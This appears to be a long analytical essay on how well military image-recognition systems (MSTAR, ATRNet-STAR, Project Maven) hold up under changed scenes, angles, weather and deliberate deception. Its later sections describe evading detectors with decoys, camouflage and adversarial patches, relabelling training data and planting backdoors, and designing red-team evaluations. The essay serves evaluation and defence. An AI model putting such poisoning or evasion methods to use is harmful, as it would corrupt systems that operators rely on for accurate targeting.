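Military researchers working on synthetic aperture radar were already planning for such shifts thirty years ago. This radar builds an image of the ground from microwave echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow, and the pattern changes with the direction and steepness of the view.

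The best-known test images come from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a US programme of the 1990s. The public set shows ten types of military vehicle. Under its "standard operating condition", researchers train a program on images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal (the "depression angle") and test it on images taken at 15 degrees.

The programme also defined "extended operating conditions" to represent real battlefields. In *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) list a range of depression angles, vehicles with moving parts in different positions or different equipment, partly hidden vehicles, and variation among vehicles of one type. They argue that a program which compares new images with measured examples works only in the situations those examples cover. They prefer programs that use a model of the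 vehicle to predict how it would look in a new situation.

Keydel and colleagues were not neutral, because they were promoting the approach that MSTAR was meant to advance. But their objection applies equally to modern neural networks, which also learn from measured examples, and it isn't resolved by a near-perfect score on images taken two degrees from the training angle.

According to Shaya, Schumacher and colleagues found in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by using the ground around the vehicles, which was the same in the training and test images. They warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions.

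The set is nevertheless still the field's main benchmark. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, report that more than half of studies on radar target recognition still rely on it, although scores have levelled off near 99 percent. Most of its public images come from one location.

### Recognising a vehicle that isn't in the picture

Shaya measured how much a modern network, ConvNeXt-Small, can learn from the ground alone. The network was pretrained on ordinary photographs and then trained on MSTAR. It identified the correct vehicle in 99.1 percent of test images, averaged over three training runs.

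Shaya then blanked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of every 128 × 128 image and trained the network again. This removed the vehicle and left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still classified 73.3 percent of the images correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Perhaps each vehicle stood on its own patch of ground throughout the collection, but the details that could confirm this are not public.

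When the network trained on only a central square containing the vehicle, it scored 98.5 percent. Either part of the image is therefore enough for a high score, and the earlier result does not mean that the background supplies 73 of the 99 points. A separate question is whether a network trained on whole images relies on the background. Shaya cites a 2021 study in which Belloni and colleagues removed the background from such a network's test images. Accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent, almost as far as when they hid the vehicle (27 percent). The network had not seen blanked images before, which may explain part of both drops. Geng and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping in different backgrounds, and accuracy still fell to between 50 and 60 percent.

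### From 96.8 to 22.8 percent

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. It has 40 types of civilian vehicle, four depression angles and five scenes. Its standard split divides images from all the scenes at random between training and test. On that split, Shaya's network scored 90.8 percent with whole images and 63.3 percent with the vehicle removed, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing.

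In a second official split, the network trains on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil and is tested on vehicles at a factory, in a city and in woodland.

| What the network could see | Accuracy on training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Removing the background raised accuracy on new scenes by eight points, with gains in all three. So the background, which had helped the network in familiar scenes, lowered its accuracy in new ones.

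But the background shortcut explains only part of the drop in accuracy. Even with the outer background removed, accuracy fell by 64 points between the familiar and the new scenes. Some of that may be due to the ground, because the square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle's bounding box was only 45, so the surroundings filled about two thirds of the square. The rest presumably comes from changes in how the vehicles themselves appear, but the experiment can't separate the two causes.

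The 96.8 percent is also somewhat inflated, because Shaya measured it on the same held-out images used to choose the best version of each network, and some of those images may be near-duplicates of training images. A fairer starting figure would be lower, but not by close to 74 points.

Every image in these experiments contained one vehicle, which the network had to name from a list of 10 or 40, so 22.8 percent is neither a recall nor a precision for finding vehicles. A detector that only had to tell vehicles from empty ground might do much better in a new scene, since confusing two models of truck would not count as an error. It might also raise many false alarms, which cannot be measured without empty images.

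### New viewing angles

Shaya next changed the depression angle and kept the scenes mixed. Shaya trained each network on 230 images per vehicle type, taken at one, two or three of the four available angles, and tested it at an angle it had not trained on. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 percent when tested at that same angle.

Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. (A direct average of the individual results gives 38 percent for the middle figure.)

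The results behind those averages vary widely. A network trained at 30 degrees scored 71 percent at 45 degrees, but one trained at 45 degrees scored only 42 percent at 60 degrees, although the gap was 15 degrees in both cases. So an operator can't predict the loss of accuracy from the size of the gap alone. Shaya suggests that shadows and the strongest reflections change fastest at steep angles, but has not tested this.

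### Maven's published accuracy

Project Maven, the US military's most famous attempt to use such recognition in the field, began in 2017 by picking out objects in drone video and later expanded to satellite images. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes Maven's target-recognition models from the Maven Smart System, a software platform that displays their detections alongside other intelligence. Figures for the platform's speed therefore don't measure how well the models recognise objects.

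The most widely quoted accuracy figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that article, says Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The training data emphasised deserts, and the success rate dropped in other environments. Air Force Times, citing the same article, reports that the rate was below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data.

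Neither account defines a correct identification. If the 60 percent is recall, Maven missed four targets in ten, and the false alarm rate is unknown. If it is precision, four alarms in ten were false, and the number of misses is unknown. It could also be the share of vehicles that Maven named correctly after finding them, as in Shaya's experiments. The accounts also omit the number of images, the threshold, and whether the analysts had limited time and the same images as Maven. They give no score for analysts in bad weather either, so the figures don't show whether snow or haze reduces the software's accuracy more than the analysts'.

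Older figures have the same defect. According to a Defense One report reposted by Deep Blue Horizon (2017), Maven's software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time a few days into a field trial in the Middle East in December 2017. Accuracy rose to around 80 percent after just over a week and several software updates. But Kraus (2026) writes that early Maven detections were wrong more than half the time, in a passage about the project's use in Somalia in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book on Maven. Both statements can be true, because the second describes the share of alarms that were false and the first may describe something else, in another place.

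Ukraine was a clearer case of distribution shift. Early in the Russian invasion of 2022, Maven's models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, Manson explains in the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The Americans gathered more satellite images, had contractors retrain the models overnight, and began to find Russian equipment. By May, Kraus writes, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine, with a record of 267 in one day. That shows the system had become useful, but a count of possible targets doesn't show how many were real or how many real ones the models missed.

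Since then officials have talked more about speed than accuracy. A faster detector is more useful, but not necessarily more accurate. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, took over Maven's imagery work in 2023. In Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025), the agency's director said the delay between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80 percent. He partly credited work to improve the models' accuracy, but the article gives no accuracy figure. A speaker in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* called the speed of producing detections the best measure of a year's progress.

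No public figure appears to have replaced Bloomberg's 60 percent, although official evaluations exist. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that NGA has written formal evaluation criteria and accredited two imagery models, one of them from Maven. Inspectors general completed the Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* in February 2026, but it is classified. The 60 percent figure may well be out of date, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

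*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) argues that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate. A rise in civilian deaths would not by itself show that the models perform badly, since deaths also depend on how many strikes commanders order and where. But shorter delays are not evidence of accuracy, so advocates who claim that Maven made strikes more accurate need other evidence.

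### The case for faster adoption

In *Sensing the Threat* (2026), Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, takes nearly the opposite view. She argues that computer vision is already mature for detecting changes across wide areas and tracking objects over time. In her view, the greater risk is that American agencies will adopt it too slowly while China builds it into routine operations.

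Her starting point is the volume of imagery. According to *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*, NGA expects the data it receives to more than triple by fiscal year 2032. CSIS cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. People cannot examine all of this imagery, so if an imperfect detector isn't used, often nobody looks at it.

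Pierson blames institutions for the delay. Secrecy rules keep developers from seeing the images they need for retraining. Approval processes freeze a model at the version that passed, even as the world changes. Analysts answer personally for their judgments, so agencies often hold software to a higher standard than people. She wants automated detection to become the default, with manual scanning as an exception that someone has to justify.

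She gives no accuracy figures, even though the 60 percent figure comes from Manson's Bloomberg article, her source for Maven's success. This hurts her case less than it may seem, because a mediocre detector can still find far more targets than a small team of good analysts.

Suppose analysts can examine only a tenth of the images and find 84 percent of the targets there. If the targets are spread evenly, the analysts find about 8 percent of all targets. Now suppose a detector with a recall of 60 percent searches all the images, and the analysts recognise 84 percent of the targets it flags. Together they find about 50 percent of all targets. If bad weather cuts the detector's recall to 30 percent, they still find about 25 percent.

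This calculation makes the detector look more useful than it is, because real analysts look first where they expect targets. It also treats Maven's 60 percent as recall, which may be wrong, and assumes that analysts have time to check every alarm. Even novices managed to check every alarm in the search for missile sites. Maven's number of false alarms per square kilometre is not public, so nobody outside the programme can say whether its analysts could too.

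Pierson concedes that models trained on a fixed set of images can quickly become obsolete. She also distinguishes general analysis, which often requires only knowing that an object is a tank or a truck, from targeting, which may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90. Shaya's experiments, with their long lists of vehicle types, resemble targeting, so they are weaker evidence against using computer vision to notice that a depot has suddenly filled with vehicles.

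The weak point in her proposal is making manual scanning the exception. If people examine only the alarms, they will not notice when snow or an unfamiliar landscape halves the detector's recall. The continuous retraining and cross-sensor validation she calls for would help, but only if the validation includes images in which the detector found nothing.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

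Pierson and Shaya disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Shaya tested networks that stayed fixed while conditions changed, and Pierson wants agencies to keep updating theirs. Much depends on how quickly an agency can collect and label images from a new place, and on how badly the detector performs in the meantime.

To test directly whether a detector helps, two groups of analysts could search the same new imagery for the same number of hours, one with the detector and one without. The imagery should come from places and weather absent from the training data, with enough known targets to measure recall separately in snow, forest and haze. If the group with the detector found more targets in every condition without accepting more false ones, it would be hard to justify delaying the detector's use. If that group found fewer targets in snow because the analysts assumed that unflagged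 areas were empty, automated detection would be the wrong default in snow, even if the group found more targets on average.

Repeating the test after each round of retraining would show how long recovery takes. The Ukrainian case suggests weeks or months, but technical problems also slowed the early work, and no published recall figures show when the models recovered.

### More data and larger models

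Training images from the conditions of use clearly help. Shaya's network scored 90.8 percent on ATRNet-STAR when its training data included all the test scenes and angles, and 22.8 percent when the scenes were new. Some test images may have been near-duplicates of training images, which would raise the first score, but hardly enough to account for the difference. Training on examples of harmless objects also helps, as in the search for French biogas plants.

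Varying the training angles without adding images helped less. When Shaya spread the same number of images over more angles, average accuracy at a 15-degree gap stayed at 56 to 58 percent. Adding a distant angle sometimes lowered accuracy. A network trained only on images from 30 degrees scored 71 percent at 45 degrees, but one trained on images split between 15 and 30 degrees scored 64 percent, presumably because it had fewer images from 30 degrees, the more useful angle. Shaya did not test whether many more images at every angle would change this.

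Collecting images for every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical. Forty vehicles, four angles, five scenes and two radar bands make 1,600 combinations, not counting snow, season or equipment. ATRNet-STAR took nearly two years to build and still has gaps. For example, it has woodland images for only 11 of its 40 vehicles.

Adding training images from a new angle for only some vehicles can make a network worse at recognizing the others from that angle. In another experiment, Shaya trained the network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees, but on images of the other ten only at 15 degrees. At 60 degrees, it identified those ten correctly 9.0 percent of the time, compared with 22.4 percent when it was trained without any 60-degree images. It classified nearly 90 percent of the ten types' 60-degree images as one of the other 30 types, apparently because it had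 learned to associate the steep view itself with those 30.

The network had to choose one of the 40 names, so it could not report a vehicle as unknown. Its accuracy on the other 30 was 69 percent, so a user who tested only those would have overestimated its accuracy at that angle.

The other hope is larger models that learn from large general datasets before engineers adapt them to a task. Pierson writes that these "foundation models" already generalise across sensors and environments with fewer labelled images. Liu and colleagues also found them effective compared with other methods, but reported that changes of scene and angle remained unsolved problems.

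Shaya tested SARATR-X, which had learned by filling in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. On whole MSTAR images, it and ConvNeXt-Small both scored 99.1 percent. SARATR-X scored higher when the vehicle was blanked out, at 79.2 percent against 73.3, but lower in ATRNet-STAR's new scenes, at 16.8 percent against 22.8.

Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt-Small does. But the test with blanked vehicles shows only that SARATR-X can extract more from the background when there is nothing else to use. In the new scenes, removing the background raised its accuracy by nine points, compared with eight for ConvNeXt-Small, so its reliance there was about the same. The official results for the scene change are poor for both networks and rank them the other way round, at 19.5 percent for SARATR-X and 16.5 for ConvNeXt, so training details may decide which one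 scores higher.

That is evidence against only one model, and 180,000 images is a small collection by current standards. Liu and colleagues found fewer than 200,000 usable target images in all the public radar sets. A government with its own archive could train on far more, and these experiments don't rule out that a much larger model would work on new scenes.

Simulation could fill some gaps without new flights. Engineers can use a computer model of a vehicle to generate radar images from any angle, an approach that Keydel and colleagues favoured in 1996. But simulated images differ from measured ones, so training on them introduces another shift between the training data and the real images.

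In the meantime, Shaya proposes a rule that works with the existing network. The radar operator always knows the depression angle of a new image, so software can compare it with the training angles for each type of vehicle and send the image to an analyst if the closest training angle is too different. The rule would flag a familiar truck seen from a steeper angle than in training, but it would miss a new kind of background at a familiar angle, which caused the fall to 22.8 percent.

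## Decoys, camouflage and patterns made to fool a detector

Snow and unfamiliar terrain lower a detector's recall by accident. An opponent can lower it on purpose, by choosing the conditions in which the detector does worst. An average over past data then no longer limits the error, because the average depends on how often each condition occurred in the test:

test recall = sum over conditions of (share of test targets in the condition × recall in the condition)

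Suppose a detector finds 95 percent of missile launchers in nine kinds of surroundings but only 20 percent in a tenth, such as under trees beside a farm. If the test has the same number of launchers in each, recall is 87.5 percent. An opponent who learns of the weak spot moves every launcher under the trees, and recall falls to 20 percent, although the detector's performance in each setting has not changed. A larger test of the same kind would only measure the 87.5 percent more precisely. The opponent can also create a condition that the test left out, such as by hiding a launcher inside a fake barn.

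This freedom is limited, because a launcher has to move, take on supplies and fire, and the opponent may not know where the detector is weak. People disagree about how serious the threat is mostly because they disagree about how tight these limits are.

### Hiding, decoys and tampered training data

Hiding targets with nets, paint or a harmless-looking disguise lowers recall. Decoys, objects made to look like targets, add false alarms. In an invented example, a region contains 20 launchers, and a detector finds 18 of them and raises 60 ordinary false alarms. The opponent puts out 100 decoys, 70 of which raise alarms, and then camouflages the launchers so that the detector finds only 10.

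| Situation | Launchers found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 18 of 20 | 60 | 90% | 23% |
| 100 decoys | 18 of 20 | 130 | 90% | 12% |
| 100 decoys and camouflage | 10 of 20 | 130 | 50% | 7% |

The 90 percent recall in the detector's original test report was correct for uncamouflaged launchers. The report has no figure for decoys because the testers used none.

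Decoys can protect the launchers even if recall stays at 90 percent. If analysts have time to check only 50 alarms, picked at random, they will find about 12 launchers without deception, 6 with the decoys and 4 with decoys and camouflage.

Raising the threshold is the usual way to reduce false alarms, but here it could make things worse. In the last row, 70 percent of decoys raise an alarm at this threshold, but only 50 percent of launchers do, so a stricter threshold might well remove real launchers faster than decoys.

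An opponent with access to the training data can sabotage a detector before it is trained. If the opponent relabels every launcher of one type as a truck, the model learns to ignore that type. If testers set aside part of the same data for their test, it will contain the same wrong labels, so they will count each missed launcher of that type as a correct rejection and measure a high recall. Testing on images that a separate team collected and labelled would reveal the misses.

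A backdoor is harder to find. The opponent plants training examples that teach the model to ignore any launcher with a particular mark. The model works normally on everything else, so a test reveals the backdoor only if some of the test launchers carry the mark. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) cites several studies of backdoors in networks that analyse satellite images, including one by Brewer, Lin and Runfola. Such studies can show that an attack is possible, but not that anybody has tried it on a detector in use.

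### Printed patterns on real and model cars

Much of the research on fooling detectors concerns adversarial patches, patterns that a computer has adjusted until they change a detector's output. Researchers can paste a patch into an image file, but a real opponent has to print it and place it on or near a vehicle. The patch then has to work in whatever light and at whatever distance the camera records it.

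Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) studied patches as camouflage in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, but only in digital images. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) printed theirs for *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They put patches on the roofs of three cars, or laid strips on the ground around them, and filmed the cars from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. They knew everything about the detector and had adjusted the patterns using earlier pictures of the same street and car park.

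The cars' average scores fell by between 25 and 80 percent, depending on the car, the light and the type of patch. A car with a lower score may still be detected. One that normally scores 0.9 would score about 0.68 after a 25 percent cut, which is above an alarm threshold of 0.5. Some of the effect probably came from covering the roof. In digital images of the street, a random pattern on the roof cut scores by 29 percent, compared with 71 percent for an adjusted one. The team didn't film any cars with random patterns, so the same comparison isn't possible for the real cars.

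*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports eleven field results and counts of video frames that are all identical to those of Du and colleagues, so the two papers amount to one field experiment. In its digital tests, which are new, an adjusted roof patch cut the detector's average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) from 56 to 6 percent. A random patch cut it to 20 percent, a drop of 36 points compared with 50 for the adjusted patch.

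In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that adversarial patches worked well in digital tests, where one cut a detector's average precision from 0.71 to 0.02. They then put printed patches 1.2 metres wide on a Jeep's roof and along its route in the California desert while a drone filmed, mostly from about 120 metres. In 22 videos, they could not find a single frame in which a patch worked as intended.

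Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the patches were the wrong size. In a digital example, shrinking a patch by about 10 percent made it fail. The mismatch in the desert was far greater. One patch made for satellite images would have been a 48-metre square at their scale, about forty times the width of the printed sheet. They conclude that the real-world threat may be overstated, but an opponent who designed a patch for the right scale might do better.

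In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed decals for the right scale. They restricted the decals to colours their printer could produce, to the flat surface available on a vehicle and to detail that a camera could resolve from the air. They then photographed two die-cast model vehicles from distances equivalent to altitudes of roughly 20 to 50 metres. The decals did not hide the vehicle in any of 21 pictures.

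With 95 percent confidence, this result rules out a success rate above 13.3 percent. The simulation had predicted 12.1 percent for views from nearly overhead, so the test was too small to show whether decals work less well in reality than in simulation. The 21 pictures came from only seven poses, and if all the pictures of one pose tend to have the same outcome, the limit is closer to 35 percent. A decal also succeeded in one picture that the team excluded because the camera was too close.

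In the simulation, a decal's success depended heavily on the camera's altitude and angle. Against a program that labels each pixel of an image, a decal succeeded 69 percent of the time at altitudes of 19 to 30 metres but 4 percent at 50 to 63 metres. Its success rate fell from 29 percent when the camera was almost directly overhead to zero when the camera was more than 60 degrees from the vertical. Against four detectors that draw boxes around vehicles, the decals hid at most 7 percent of the vehicles, while an ordinary decal of the same size hid up to 5 percent.

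*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reached the opposite result with a pattern that covers far more of the vehicle. Researchers projected photographs onto a whiteboard, placed an 18-centimetre model car in the scene and projected camouflage onto it. The detector missed the car in every picture, but there were few pictures, and projected light indoors is very different from paint in sunshine.

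None of these physical tests used a satellite. Du and colleagues filmed from no higher than 60 metres, though they present their results as evidence of a threat to satellite imagery. In the public satellite images that Hartnett and colleagues used for training, each pixel covers 30 centimetres, so a 2-metre decal would be about seven pixels wide and could carry little detail. A pattern that worked from orbit would probably have to cover a much larger surface.

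### Decoys and disguise in war

Armies used decoys long before detectors used neural networks. During NATO's 78-day air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Yugoslav forces put out dummy weapons. Afterwards, the Pentagon put the number of tanks NATO had hit at 120 (June 1999), NATO at 93 (September 1999), Newsweek at 14 and the Serb military at 13.

*True Blue* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) defends NATO's count of 93 tanks hit in the 1999 Kosovo air campaign. Its writer was a former consultant to the Air Force on the campaign. NATO accepted a pilot's report of a hit only if a second source, such as cockpit video, supported it, and about half the reports failed this test. Of the 1,102 strikes that passed, 25 (2.3 percent) had hit decoys.

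That figure includes only the decoys that NATO recognised, so it may make decoys look less effective than they were. NATO could have recorded a hit on a tank when cockpit video showed a bomb striking a convincing dummy. The figure also leaves out the time pilots spent examining decoys they didn't bomb. A NATO pilot writing for NDU Press (2019) recalled that decoys multiplied as the war went on.

The physical evidence narrows the range but doesn't settle it. Fisk (1999), in *Liberation Of Kosovo*, whose headline credits fake guns and painted roads with fooling NATO, reported that 250 undamaged tanks left in the first stage of the withdrawal. If NATO was right that there had been 350 tanks in Kosovo, it can have damaged or destroyed at most 100, which rules out the Pentagon's 120. Investigators later found 26 wrecked tanks and self-propelled guns, so 13 or 14 tanks looks too low unless about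 half the wrecks were guns. The Serbs had about 100 transporters to take damaged tanks away, so there may have been many more wrecks than investigators found. These figures don't show how many decoys there were or what share of them drew an attack. They also concern human pilots and analysts, and a dummy that fools a person may not fool software.

Both sides in Ukraine face AI, but the published evidence describes disguises without showing how well they work. Satellite images in The War Zone's *Russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack* show tyres on at least five Tu-95 and three Tu-160 bombers at Engels air base. The War Zone inferred that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles, because they appeared just after Ukraine announced a land-attack version of its Neptune missile.

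US Central Command's technology chief said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presents this as confirmation of why Russia puts tyres on its aircraft. But the remark was general and included no named model or measured error rate, and it doesn't establish that a tyre has ever saved a bomber.

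By mid-2026 Russian trucks had also appeared in bold stripes like the "dazzle" paint on ships in the First World War. According to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), the reasoning is that a model may not recognise striped trucks because they are unlikely to be in its training data. But people still fly the drones remotely, and a striped truck may be easier for a person to spot than a green one.

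The experts quoted in Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* expect any vivid pattern to work only briefly. Once a model's developers have enough pictures of striped trucks, the stripes could even help the model pick out military vehicles. How long that takes depends on the agency. Pierson notes that developers of targeting models have to keep updating their labels as opponents change their camouflage. None of these accounts compares detection rates for striped and plain trucks, so the claim that stripes affect the software is plausible but unproven.

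### How practical are the attacks?

Sceptics point out that an opponent rarely knows which model the other side is using. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) tested how much this matters in simulated attacks on shore cameras that look for uncrewed explosive boats. Patches on the hull hid a boat in at most 29 percent of attempts, and less often when the attacker knew less about the model. None of the 420 combinations of patch and conditions made a hostile boat look harmless, but Adhikari and colleagues describe earlier patches that made a classifier label a naval vessel as civilian.

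But an attacker can use a real fishing boat without knowing anything about the model. Reifschneider notes that Houthi forces have done this in confirmed attacks in the Red Sea, and some of their boats carried dummies that could pass for a crew. The objection that attackers need to know the model therefore applies to finely adjusted patterns but hardly at all to ordinary disguise. The objection that patterns fail when the angle or light changes also largely doesn't apply to ordinary disguise, because a fishing boat looks like a fishing boat from every side.

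A second sensor is a better defense against disguise if it measures something the opponent cannot easily fake. A "presence check" raises an alarm when the radar detects a boat that the camera does not. It catches a boat hidden by a patch, but not one disguised as a fishing boat, because both sensors then detect a boat. Reifschneider therefore compared each boat's motion with the usual motion of boats of its apparent type. When an apparent pleasure boat headed straight for the port at 15 to 20 knots, a check on how fast it was closing in flagged 94 to 95 percent of attacks, while a check on speed alone flagged 12 percent.

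The two checks together also flagged 4.9 percent of ordinary approaches, and 12.3 percent of those by pleasure boats. With one attack per 1,000 ordinary approaches, there would be about 49 false alarms for every attack, and precision would be below 2 percent. An attacker who knows the cutoffs can stay under both, but the approach then takes at least 31 minutes from six nautical miles out, which gives the defenders time to look more closely. If the attacker passes by and turns towards the port at the last moment, the warning can shrink to about a minute. All these results come from simulated attacks added to recorded ship tracks, with no radar and no real boats.

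Adding a second sensor also forces a choice about when to raise an alarm. If both sensors have to agree, a decoy must fool both, but a launcher has to hide from only one. If either sensor can raise an alarm, hiding becomes harder and decoys become more effective. With repeated views, a dummy launcher that stays put for a month will look suspicious, but the opponent can tow it around or leave the real launchers parked beside it.

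Refined patterns may not be worth the trouble. Hartnett and colleagues observe that cheap decoys and camouflage already exist and that a computed patch is most interesting if it outperforms them, but they did not make the comparison. The results for random patterns in the digital tests suggest that much of a patch's effect can come from just covering the vehicle, which a tarpaulin could also do. The failures of printed patches are therefore reassuring about those patches, but they are not evidence that detectors can handle nets, dummies and fishing boats.

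### Putting an opponent into the test

An evaluation can include an opponent by hiring one. A red team is a group that tries to defeat the system under agreed rules, and its results mean little unless the report states those rules. The most important is how much the team knows. Reifschneider distinguishes three levels:

| Level | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| White-box | the exact model, including its trained weights |
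| Grey-box | the family of models, but not the particular one |
| Black-box | neither, so the attacker prepares on a different kind of model |

White-box tests, in which the attacking team can see the detector's internals, are the most pessimistic. They are realistic if the developer started from a public model or an opponent might steal the software. The report should also give the attacking team's budget and time, and whether it could try an attack, see the result and improve it, because a test that allows one attempt doesn't measure the same thing as a test that allows a thousand.

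The detector's developers should fix the model and the threshold before the red team starts, and count false alarms as well as misses. Otherwise they could lower the threshold until the detector finds every camouflaged launcher, and leave the operator with the extra false alarms. The red team should try plain nets and simple dummies before more elaborate methods, and compare any special pattern with an ordinary covering of the same size. Shrestha and colleagues found that one of their decals hid 5.3 percent of vehicles from a detector, but an ordinary decal hid 4.9 percent, so the special pattern added little.

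For the invented launchers, a useful report would show the ordinary and worst results side by side. Without deception, recall is 90 percent and precision is 23 percent. Against a red team with camouflage and 100 decoys, recall is 50 percent and precision is 7 percent. Averaging the two recall figures would give 70 percent, which is not the recall in either case.

A detector's worst result in these tests can be too optimistic, because a better team might find a more damaging attack. It can also be too pessimistic, because reporting only the best of many patterns exaggerates an attack's success, just as picking the best of many detectors exaggerates a detector's accuracy. The team should repeat its best attack on new images. It should also count launchers rather than video frames, because frames of the same launcher are not independent.

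Testers can also work out how vulnerable a model is in principle, a limit that no real opponent is likely to reach. In simulation, Shrestha and colleagues made a separate decal for each of 24 pictures, as if the attacker knew in advance exactly what the camera would record. All 24 succeeded, compared with 42 percent when a single printable decal was used on every picture. The 42 percent figure is closer to what an opponent could do with one design.

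How much weight to give a detector's worst-case results depends on how likely the target's owner is to hide it. Few people camouflage a biogas plant, so ordinary results are a fair guide to a search for one. A missile force may leave its launchers in the open for years and hide them in the week before an attack. The detector's average accuracy over those years would be excellent, but nearly useless for judging how well it would find the launchers that week.

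## What a confidence score does and does not say

Alarms often come with a confidence score, such as 0.9. This score means a 90 percent chance that the target is real only if it is calibrated, or matches how often the detector is right. With calibrated scores, nine in ten of all alarms scored 0.9 are real.

A detector can be calibrated and still be useless. If one image tile in 1,000 contains a missile site, a program that gives every tile a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated, but it will never help anyone find a site. A detector can also rank candidates well without being calibrated. If a developer squares every score from a calibrated detector, 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.5 becomes 0.25, so the scores are no longer calibrated, but the order of the candidates and the ROC curve stay the same. A good ranking is enough for an analyst who works down a list from the top, but someone deciding whether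 a single alarm justifies an arrest needs to know the chance that it is real. People may rely heavily on a score even if it is badly calibrated.

### How testers measure calibration

Testers sort the items into groups by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its items that are targets. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over groups of (share of all items in the group × gap between average score and share of targets)

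Many studies calculate expected calibration error (ECE) by comparing the model's confidence in whichever label it chose with the share of those labels that are correct. Others compare the predicted probability that a case is a target with the share of cases that are targets. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero under both versions.

For rare targets the ECE can be tiny even when the alarms are badly calibrated. Here is an invented search of a million tiles:

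| Group | Tiles | Average score | Share that are targets | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 1,000 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 | 0.0008 |
| Silent tiles | 999,000 | 0.0001 | 0.002% | 0.00008 | 0.00008 |

An alarm scored 0.9 is real only one time in ten, yet the ECE is about 0.0009, which looks excellent. The alarms barely affect the ECE because only one tile in 1,000 raises one. *TCE* (2023) gives a real example in which several models had a small ECE on a very unbalanced dataset, but none was well calibrated by a stricter measure.

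The remedy is to measure the gap only among the alarms, where it is 0.8 in this example. A precise estimate requires a fair number of checked alarms. If nine of ten alarms scored 0.9 prove real, the exact 95 percent interval for the true share runs from 55 to 99.7 percent.

Even then, the measure leaves out misses. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that a target the detector failed to report has no confidence score. According to *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025), standard object detectors also do not estimate the probability that a region is empty, so an analyst looking at an area of the map with no detections has no score to consult.

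A guarantee about the average can hide failures on the rarer class. Conformal prediction gives each item a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set includes the right one at a chosen average rate. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) tested it at a guaranteed rate of 90 percent on software that searches for promising drug molecules. Where the rarer class made up 46 percent of the data, the rate for that class fell short by less than a percentage point. Where it made up 23 percent, the rate fell short by 25 points, and in a dataset where the class was rarer still, by 51. Setting the guarantee separately for each class closed nearly all of the gap, but the sets for the rarer classes then included both labels more often.

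### The Air Force test

The best-known military example of a badly calibrated confidence score comes from *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a December 2021 Defense One report. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target-recognition program. The program first used data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. Testers then switched to another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but rated its own accuracy at 90 percent. He blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should stop pursuing such programs.

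Those remarks are nearly all that is public. The report doesn't name the program, give the number of images or define a correct answer. The 90 percent could be the program's average score or the share of cases in which its score was high. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so outsiders can't tell which change made the program perform worse. Later accounts have added errors. Military Times says the 25 percent was "in real conditions", which the original report does not say, and HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* wrongly describes the target as a surface-to-air missile.

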